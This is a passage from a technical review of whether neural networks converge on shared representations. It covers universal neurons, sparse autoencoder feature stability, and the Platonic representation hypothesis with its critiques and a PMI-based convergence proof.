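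Most of these units have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a universal unit that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other units respond to places in Canada, in medical texts, or when the previous token contains a comma. Some are easier to understand by their effect on the output, such as one that changes the probability that the next token will be a year. Universal units are few, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that deleting them significantly worsens the model's predictions.

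### Larger models have more shared units but a smaller share of them

The figure of 1–5% might reflect the small size of these models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5) with up to 30 billion weights, and image models with up to 5 billion. The families differ in training data and design details, so this is a harder test than changing the seed. Two units counted as shared if each was the other's closest match.

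This criterion always yields at least one pair, because the two units that correlate most strongly across any two networks are each other's closest match. The researchers therefore tested untrained networks the same way and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. In trained networks, the number of shared units followed a power law, R = cNᵅ, where N is the number of units and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units has roughly three to five times as many shared ones, so the proportion shared falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

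Dravid and colleagues explain this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so that many units respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Two networks are unlikely to mix the same features in the same way, so only features that have a unit more or less to themselves produce a match. In their model, the feature of rank r is worth r^(−β) to the network, with β greater than 1, and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single unit isolates it. Making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns, and the total amount of isolation available is proportional to the number of units. The best allocation maximises

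Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for all the rest. Adding up these values gives a total that grows like r₀^β. Since the total cannot exceed κN, r₀ grows like N^(1/β), which is slower than N. The exponents that the researchers measured would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

Their model also predicts that the shared units should become more selective as networks grow, while the others stay mixed. Rough measures of selectivity were consistent with this in both language and image models. One shared unit in a Pythia model responds so specifically to JavaScript that the researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1, while another unit that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other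 model scored 0.09.

The explanation fits the data well, but Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how gradient descent works. Their measurements also do not settle whether larger networks converge in the stronger sense of becoming more alike, because larger networks share more units but not a larger proportion of their units.

### Networks that add on a clock

With text and photographs, nobody knows in advance which features a network could have used. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group operations, for which the possible features can be listed mathematically. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every step can be undone. One of their groups, C₁₁₃, consists of the numbers from 0 to 112, added as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7.

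A network can solve this task by turning numbers into rotations:

1. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113.
2. Add the angles for a and b. Going past a full turn brings the total back to the start of the circle, just as the clock does.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

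A single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. With frequencies 16, 30 and 56 weighted equally, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 2.36.

Any k from 1 to 56 works, and larger values only repeat these circles in mirror image, so the task has 56 equally good frequencies. (Mathematicians call them representations of the group, a third sense of the word.) Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks from different seeds, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, another 43, 49, 52 and 53, another 19, 25, 33 and 56, and the last 11, 12 and 18. Only frequency 56 appeared in more than one network. The frequencies accounted for 95%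 to 98% of the variation in each network's output scores, which leaves little room for some other method that all four networks shared.

Here the task determines the family of solutions, but which members of that family a network uses depends on its seed. This difference is more than a choice of axes because it changes which numbers have similar representations. If a network weights frequencies 16, 30 and 56 equally, numbers eight apart are the most similar, with an average cosine of 0.79. In a network that uses 11, 12 and 18, the average cosine for those numbers is only 0.20. Two networks can therefore use the same method and give the same answers but have different similarity structures.

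The result may not carry over to natural data. Clock addition has 56 interchangeable frequencies because of its symmetry, and photographs have no obvious counterpart. The rotation account is also less complete for more complicated groups. For the symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon, it explained between 46% and 68% of the variation in output scores in three networks. Gurnee and colleagues note that the study describes its evidence on universality as "mixed".

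### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of units

If many units respond to mixtures of features, comparing units will miss features that networks have in common. Researchers try to separate the mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the one they are studying. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, and then reconstructs h from z:

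z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while σ, or a penalty, keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z stands for one feature, and the matching column of W₂ gives that feature's direction in the original network. The set of these directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. Many features seem to have a single clear meaning, and some researchers hoped the dictionaries would list the features a network really uses.

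In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' random seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, using an algorithm that made the paired directions as similar as possible. They did this once for the directions the autoencoder reads from and once for the directions it writes to. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

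Dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in another dictionary responded to something quite different.

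Each of these figures comes from a single network, with only the tool's seed varied, so they do not show that networks with different seeds learn different features. They do call into question whether a network's features are well-defined units that a researcher could list and count. If the tool can produce two lists of features that mostly disagree for the same network, a similar disagreement between the lists for two networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

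The amount of disagreement also depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies that used the older type and smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B and one type of autoencoder, 2% of features met the strict criterion for a match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality hardly changed over that range, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize.

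### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less discouraging interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The agreement is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because Gerasimov's team used autoencoders with fewer features and compared only the directions that the autoencoders write to.

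Deleting unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and mentioned phrases more often for stable features.

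Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the unstable features spanned in different runs. The individual features rarely reappeared, but the subspace from one run was a good approximation to the subspace from another. This can happen if, for example, many features lie in one plane. An autoencoder can describe that plane with any of countless sets of axes, and the random seed determines which set it finds.

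They checked this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

The artificial example shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that they do so in every case in GPT-2. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. In an untrained GPT-2, almost all the stable features disappeared, so the stable features of the trained model reflect something it learned. However, automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well,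 so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

### One dictionary for several language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features from two models that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether features that lay close together in one model had partners that lay close together in the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, a measure based on canonical correlation gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Groups of features about one subject were often arranged similarly too. In two Pythia models, 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group.

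These scores are well above chance, but they cover only part of each dictionary. The researchers dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top token in common, and kept only one-to-one matches, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Measures based on canonical correlation are also lenient, since they ignore stretching. When Lan and colleagues correlated the distances between features instead, the Gemma models scored 0.195, which is far above the 0.0004 for random pairs but shows much weaker agreement than the other scores. Lan and colleagues also used Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all of these started from the same seed. It is unclear how much a common seed matters for models with layers of different widths.

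When dictionaries are trained separately and matched afterwards, the instability of separate training runs affects the matching. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training one dictionary for four language models at once, each with about a billion weights and from a different developer. Each model has its own W₁ and W₂, but all four share the same list of features. The features that are active when one model reads a piece of text must reconstruct all four models' activations on that text.

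The common dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. A description that was clear for at least one model usually fitted the same feature in the others, although only 17% of features had such a description. The features' effects on the models' outputs agreed less well, with correlations of about 0.5 between models, so two models may use a feature differently even if it responds to the same things in both.

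Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the autoencoder for making the models share features. Ognev and colleagues' tests with new models are less open to this objection. They froze the dictionary and fitted only a new W₁ and W₂ for a model that was not used to create it. In four tests, each leaving out one of the original models, the frozen dictionary reached 97% to 98% of the quality of the omitted model's own separate dictionary. It also reached 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture. This is good evidence that the dictionary suits language models in general, or at least small ones that learned from similar text, but it does not show that any of the models would yield these features on its own.

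### Which features recur

Importance and frequency seem to explain much of why some features recur and others don't. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, but also that many unmatched features were active more often than some matched ones. A common feature can still fail to recur if it lies in a subspace with many equally good sets of axes.

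The argument from convergence assumes that independent learners reach the same representations. This is therefore plausible for common features, some subspaces and, in clock addition, the family of solutions, but false for most individual units, even in networks with the same design and data. Where only the seed varied, the differences must be due to chance. The cause of the agreement is harder to identify, because those networks had everything else in common.

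## Do networks trained on different kinds of data converge?

A network trained on photographs and one trained on text share no training examples and usually have different tasks. Agreement between their representations would therefore support the argument from convergence more strongly than agreement between networks that differ only in their random seed.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

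Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images, text or sound) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They mean a representation of the probability distribution behind the data, which is roughly how often different events occur together. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. The shadows correspond to the training data.

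Huh and colleagues' hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Bansal and colleagues had already described this possibility and called it the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that the shared representation reflects the reality that produced the data. Similarity scores directly measure only whether the networks are alike. The hypothesis also predicts that networks become more alike as they grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, so supporting it requires showing this trend, not just similarity above chance.

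Huh and colleagues looked for such a trend in 78 vision networks, which they tested on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a network did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. They grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and measured how alike the members of each group were, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that solved more tasks were more like one another.

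The groups probably differed in more than competence, though. Forty-nine of the 78 networks were small and shared a single design, and each was trained on a different image collection, some of them synthetic. If these networks made up most of the weaker groups, they may have disagreed partly because their training images were so different.

To compare vision networks with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network processed each image and a language model processed its caption. The researchers didn't know in advance which layers would match, so they compared every pair of layers and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model predicted text from web pages, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also had representations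 more similar to those of the language models.

The vision networks that agreed most with language models were versions of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Their agreement decreased after further training to label photographs, so the training task seems to affect how much vision and language networks agree.

Even so, the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. At that level, two networks share on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance, since unrelated networks would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences.

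They also counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those that often occurred together were close. They made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All of these arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours. This shows that images and text can contain the same pattern, but it covers one simple domain, and the arrangement for images came directly from the counts, not from a network.

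Huh and colleagues did not expect complete convergence in every case. Text may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by what each network can represent. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions led to more agreement.

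### How width and depth inflate the scores

More capable language models usually have more layers and more units in each layer. Gröger and colleagues show that either increase can raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common.

Width matters for CKA, which compares two tables of similarities between inputs. The tables include each input's similarity to itself. Suppose that both networks produce only random numbers. With a few units, some pairs of inputs will look similar by luck. With a great many units, the luck averages out, and each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so they match. For two layers of d independent random units and a collection of n inputs, the expected score is roughly

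chance CKA ≈ d/(d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.11 for layers of 128 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. The effect of width is smaller in real networks, because their units are correlated, but it does not disappear. In vision networks, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between width and the score attainable by chance. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the number of units.

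Depth matters because researchers keep the best score from all pairs of layers. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer network have 3,200. The best of 3,200 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 288. This raises scores on every measure, including the neighbour score, although the effect grows slowly with the number of pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by applying their shuffling method to the whole procedure. They repeatedly shuffle the captions among the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and keep the best score from all pairs of layers each time. They then set a threshold that only about 5% of these best scores exceed. When they instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, random data still gave higher scores for deeper networks.

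They applied the correction to 204 pairs, formed from 12 language models and 17 vision networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' skill from 0.86 to 0.45. For a variant of CKA that already allows for much of the effect of width, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For the neighbour score, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction removes much of the CKA evidence for a trend but not the evidence that vision networks and language models have something in common. The original case for the hypothesis also remains largely intact, because Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA and relied on the neighbour score.

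Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, but find little evidence that they are converging on a shared global arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and see it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because two networks with the same global arrangement would also have the same neighbourhoods. Video networks gave similar results, although the neighbour score rose clearly with language skill only for the larger video networks.

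They add that the networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. On a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs, most pairs of networks showed no agreement beyond chance. This test may be too strict. It treats each input as similar to almost nothing but itself, so any two networks score close to 1 and real agreement can barely raise the score.

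### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison between local and global measures changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on how large the similarities are. If only the neighbour score shows a trend, either difference could be the reason.

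To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. An algorithm can build one by going through the pairs of items from the closest to the furthest apart and linking a pair only if no chain of earlier links already connects it. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

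In the six-item example used for the neighbour score, the trees share four of their five links (cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car and car–van), so the score is 0.8. The remaining link connects the truck to the van in network A and to the car in network B. Unrelated networks would on average share 2/n of their links, where n is the number of items. That is 0.33 for six items and about 0.002 for 1,024.

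You et al. applied this measure to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same shuffling correction. The trees became more alike as the networks grew, much as the neighbourhoods did, and the tree and neighbourhood similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They concluded that networks are converging globally as well as locally on which items are related.

The high correlation also raises a doubt about this conclusion, because the tree score may largely repeat what the neighbour score measures. A spanning tree uses the shortest links it can, so most of its links probably join near neighbours, and only a few cross between regions. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long, and that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

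Their test of distances is more convincing. They kept the same shared neighbours and shared links, but gave each a weight according to how closely the two networks agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B|/τ)

Here D_A and D_B are the lengths in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable, and τ sets how strict the test is. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1, and 0.00007 when τ = 0.01.

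With these weights, the average neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. Some fall was inevitable because a stricter test gives every imperfect match less weight. More importantly, agreement increased less with network size as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. You et al. found the same pattern with another distance measure and in 143 pairs of video and language networks.

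This comparison keeps the neighbours and links the same and changes only the requirement for equal distances, so it is better evidence than the narrow version of CKA that distances converge much less than neighbourhoods do. It also suggests that the contrast between local and global measures came largely from how they treat distance. Here, whether a measure was local or global made a clear difference only in the strictest tests. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still agreed more than chance on the distances between neighbours, but only 40.2% did so on the lengths of links in the tree.

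### What happens with fifteen million items

All of these image–text comparisons used 1,024 items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a small collection can show only coarse agreement. If it contains just two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both a vision network and a language model, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the two networks might give the same car different nearest neighbours, both reasonable. The vision network's might be a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model's might be one whose caption names the same make and model.

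To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours in two larger collections, one of a million items from Wikipedia and one of 15 million from the wider web. They removed duplicates first. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images without labels or captions, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion weights. With 15 million items, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

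A fall alone would be weak evidence, because agreeing on one neighbour out of millions is harder than agreeing on one out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested pairs of networks from the same modality. For k = 1, as the collection grew, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 networks. Networks in one family have similar training, which makes agreement more likely. But agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, whose training methods differ, also held up much better than agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA.

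A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than unrelated networks would get with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues consider this irrelevant, because networks with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. That seems a valid objection to full convergence, but the comparison with unrelated networks also means that the two modalities have much more in common than the low scores suggest.

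The score remained stable when k was always 1% of the collection, which is about the same proportion as the original ten neighbours out of 1,024. With 15 million items, this meant comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. As the collection grows, vision and language networks therefore continue to agree to a similar extent about an item's broad surroundings, but their agreement about its closest neighbours almost disappears.

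The same fall occurred with other choices of layers and other pairs of networks, and when Koepke and colleagues compared text with audio and video. They also used Google's Gemini to write new captions, averaging 478 words, for a million images. The longer captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew, so short captions were not the main cause.

### Several captions for one image

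An image can have many good captions, and a caption can fit many images. But in their mathematical argument for convergence, Huh and colleagues assume that every observation corresponds to exactly one event, which would make images and captions correspond one to one. They also treated each image and its caption as a unique pair in their test collection.

Koepke and colleagues tested what happens without this assumption. One of their data sets had 12 generated images for each caption, and another had 11 generated captions for each image. The neighbour score for k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

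The neighbour score can fall without the networks agreeing any less. When a caption has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of each image are likely to be the other 11, while the caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other images. The two lists then differ even if both networks represent everything sensibly. On the same activations, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images per caption grew, and between 0.47 and 0.50 as the number of captions per image grew. Representational similarity analysis, which here correlates the two networks' rankings of the distances between items, was also stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall as a defect of the neighbour score.

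The same defect could explain part of the fall with 15 million items. Even without duplicates, a large collection contains many images that fit the same caption. Comparisons within one modality do not rule this out, because two vision networks receive the same image and two language models receive the same caption.

This objection applies less to their ImageNet experiments, because those use measures that stayed stable as the collection grew. With detailed captions, vision networks agreed with language networks 83% to 92% as much as they agreed with one another when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as much when measured by the order of distances.

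CKA is higher because it depends mostly on the few directions with the most variation. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the top three carried 80% of its weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three directions in each network, the orders of distances had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.55 when they included all directions. For pairs of networks from the same modality, including all directions barely lowered the correlation. The other directions therefore contain structure that networks of one modality share with each other but not with networks of the other modality.

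Vision and language networks evidently share some structure finer than broad categories. Within single ImageNet classes, their agreement about the order of distances still reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision networks. But they rarely agree on the single closest item among millions.

Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Huh and colleagues had left open whether differences in information would limit convergence in practice. Koepke and colleagues take the plateau to mean that the modalities organise the same information differently. Their interpretation is plausible, but even a very long caption may omit details that a vision network relies on, such as the exact texture of a surface.

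### Newer language models

If the hypothesis is right, later and better language models should agree more with vision networks than the models in the original study did. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models: 19 that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 newer ones. They returned to the original set-up, with 1,024 items and k = 10. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line to the earlier models, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from the benchmark score, and tested whether the line also worked for the newer ones. Their measure of success was

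R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is a model's actual agreement with DINOv2, âᵢ is the line's prediction, and ā is the average agreement of the models tested. A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the 19 earlier models | R² for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
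| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued for predicting text and for common sense. On the other four benchmarks, the language models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off while the models continued to improve. The result on GSM8K is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the trend line did not fit even the earlier models well. The result on ARC is stronger evidence, because the line fitted those models about as well as it did for WikiText.

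Developers now train models further to follow instructions or to reason, which might make the models' representations less like those of vision networks. This probably doesn't fully explain why the trend failed to continue, because it also failed among newer models without this extra training, for which R² was negative on all six benchmarks. R² was also negative on all six when Koepke and colleagues replaced the neighbour score with CKA or with the order of distances.

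They did not test newer vision networks along with the newer language models, so the vision networks could be what limits agreement, although it levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. They also tested only language models whose activations outside researchers can read, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and none had many more than 70 billion weights. Agreement could still rise again in the strongest models of 2026.

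### Where the critics disagree

Gröger and colleagues find that local agreement survives but global convergence largely does not. Koepke and colleagues find that coarse agreement survives but the finest local agreement does not. Much of this conflict arises because the two groups use "local" differently. Gröger and colleagues count the ten nearest items out of 1,024 as local. Koepke and colleagues call the same neighbourhoods coarse, because in a larger collection they would contain thousands of items.

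The results themselves fit together fairly well once the size of the neighbourhood is expressed as a share of the collection:

| Items in the collection | k | Share of the collection | Does the neighbour score rise with language skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | About 10% | Yes, but it levels off among larger models |
| 1,024 | 10 | About 1% | Yes |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | Yes |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.001% | No clear trend |

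The result for k = 100 comes from Gröger and colleagues, and the results for a million items come from Koepke and colleagues. Better language models seem to match vision networks more closely on an item's general neighbourhood. For very large neighbourhoods, agreement stops improving among the larger models, and for the very closest neighbours, it improves little or not at all with better models.

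The critics disagree more about global structure. You and colleagues find a global trend in their spanning trees, whereas Gröger and colleagues find little trend in CKA. Both findings could hold if networks converge on which items are related but not on how far apart they are. However, the trees had only 1,024 items. In a collection of millions, the links would be much shorter and would depend on finer distinctions, so the trees might match much less closely.

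Koepke and colleagues also criticise Gröger and colleagues for using Wikipedia's original captions, which are often so short that they limit how much agreement can be found. When Koepke and colleagues gave the same 1,024 images longer captions, agreement was considerably higher. Corrected CKA scores rose from 0.66 for the shortest new captions to 0.82 for longer ones, so a substantial part of the global arrangement is shared. This does not restore the trend, because CKA can be high for all language models without rising as the models improve.

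All the results are compatible with the weaker hypothesis that vision and language networks come to group things in roughly the same way, and that their groupings become more alike as the language model improves, at least up to a point. The results are also compatible with lasting differences in how far apart the networks place things and in which things are closest neighbours. So for networks trained on different kinds of data, the first premise of the argument from convergence holds only if "the same representations" means a partly shared similarity structure. That could be enough to place dogs nearer to wolves than to lightbulbs in both networks, but it leaves much of each network's representation of dogs unaccounted for.

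## What makes networks converge when they do?

Measuring trained networks does not easily show whether they agree because of the data, the task or something they shared before training. Several researchers have therefore used mathematics to work out when two learners would have to agree.

### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues start from a standard description of training. Out of the set F of all functions that a network could compute, training looks for the function f that minimises

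E[L(f, x)] + R(f)

where E[L(f, x)] is the average error on the data and R is a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. They propose three pressures towards convergence, which correspond to parts of this description.

Under the multitask scaling hypothesis, each task and each training example rules out some representations because they would lead to too many errors. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer are also good enough for judging how far away the animal is. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks in one. They accept that specialised networks might not converge, since predicting protein structure may have little in common with keeping a car in its lane.

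The capacity hypothesis concerns F. Suppose one representation is the best. Two small networks may be unable to compute it and may end up with different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and therefore to each other, even if their architectures differ.

Larger networks also have more ways to fit the same data, which by itself would make them diverge. According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks tend toward simple fits, and larger networks do so more strongly. Developers deliberately create some of this bias by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but some of it seems to arise without any explicit penalty.

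The multitask pressure comes from the data and the task, while capacity and simplicity bias are properties of the learner. If networks converge because they are all biased toward the same simple solutions, then this shared, built-in bias helps explain their agreement, which contradicts the second premise of the argument from convergence.

The multitask pressure cannot produce full agreement unless the learner is also biased toward some solutions. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and its constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input. No additional task could rule out this change, yet it alters the distances between activations in that layer. Huh and colleagues recognise that networks can fit the same data with different internal representations, and they rely on simplicity bias to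 narrow the choice. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) narrows it by considering only minimal solutions, roughly those without irrelevant dimensions, and concludes that two such solutions to the same hard task have very similar representations. That conclusion is limited to networks that share a task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis also covers networks with different tasks.

### Deriving similarities from the data

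Huh and colleagues also prove that learners converge in an idealised case. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each event produces one observation, such as an image or a word, and no two events produce the same one. The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns to distinguish genuine pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from mixed pairs, which were drawn independently. It represents each observation as a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is genuine. The proof goes as follows:

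1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a genuine pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of the two observations separately. A mixed pair consists of a and b with probability P(a)P(b).
2. If a share q of all pairs is genuine, the true odds that the pair (a, b) is genuine are qP(a, b) to (1 − q)P(a)P(b).
3. The objective is lowest when the learner's odds equal the true odds. Taking logarithms gives

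f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log[q / (1 − q)]

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair. The probabilities in the data therefore determine all the similarities, up to a constant, regardless of the random seed.

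However, vectors with the required dot products may not exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do if the probabilities are smooth enough, which roughly means that the PMI does not vary too much between pairs of different events.

Suppose a world has only three events: rain (probability 0.4), thunder (0.2) and sunshine (0.4). The order of a pair matters, so rain followed by thunder and thunder followed by rain are counted separately, each with a probability of 0.10.

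| Pair | Probability together | Probability by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| rain, thunder | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| rain, sunshine | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.375 | −0.98 |
| thunder, thunder | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| thunder, sunshine | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| sunshine, sunshine | 0.32 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.69 |

If 60% of the pairs are genuine, the constant is log 1.5, or 0.41. The vectors (0.90, 0, 0) for rain, (0.70, 0.78, 0) for thunder and (−0.64, −0.68, 0.47) for sunshine have the right dot products, apart from rounding. For example, the dot product of rain and thunder is 0.63, which is 0.22 + 0.41.

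The proof extends to different kinds of data when their items match one to one. Suppose one learner sees photographs and another reads words, with exactly one photograph and one word for each event. The photograph of rain occurs exactly when the word "rain" does, so the probabilities in the table and the PMI values are the same for both learners. If both also have the same share of genuine pairs, their vectors can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

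The two learners no longer agree if the camera cannot distinguish two of the events. Suppose that rain and thunder both produce a photograph of a dark sky. The probability of a dark sky is 0.6, and the probability of two dark skies together is 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.52, so the PMI of dark sky with itself is log(0.52/0.36) = 0.37. The PMI of dark sky and sunshine is log(0.08/0.24) = −1.10, whereas the learner that reads words has −0.98 for rain and sunshine and −1.39 for thunder and sunshine.

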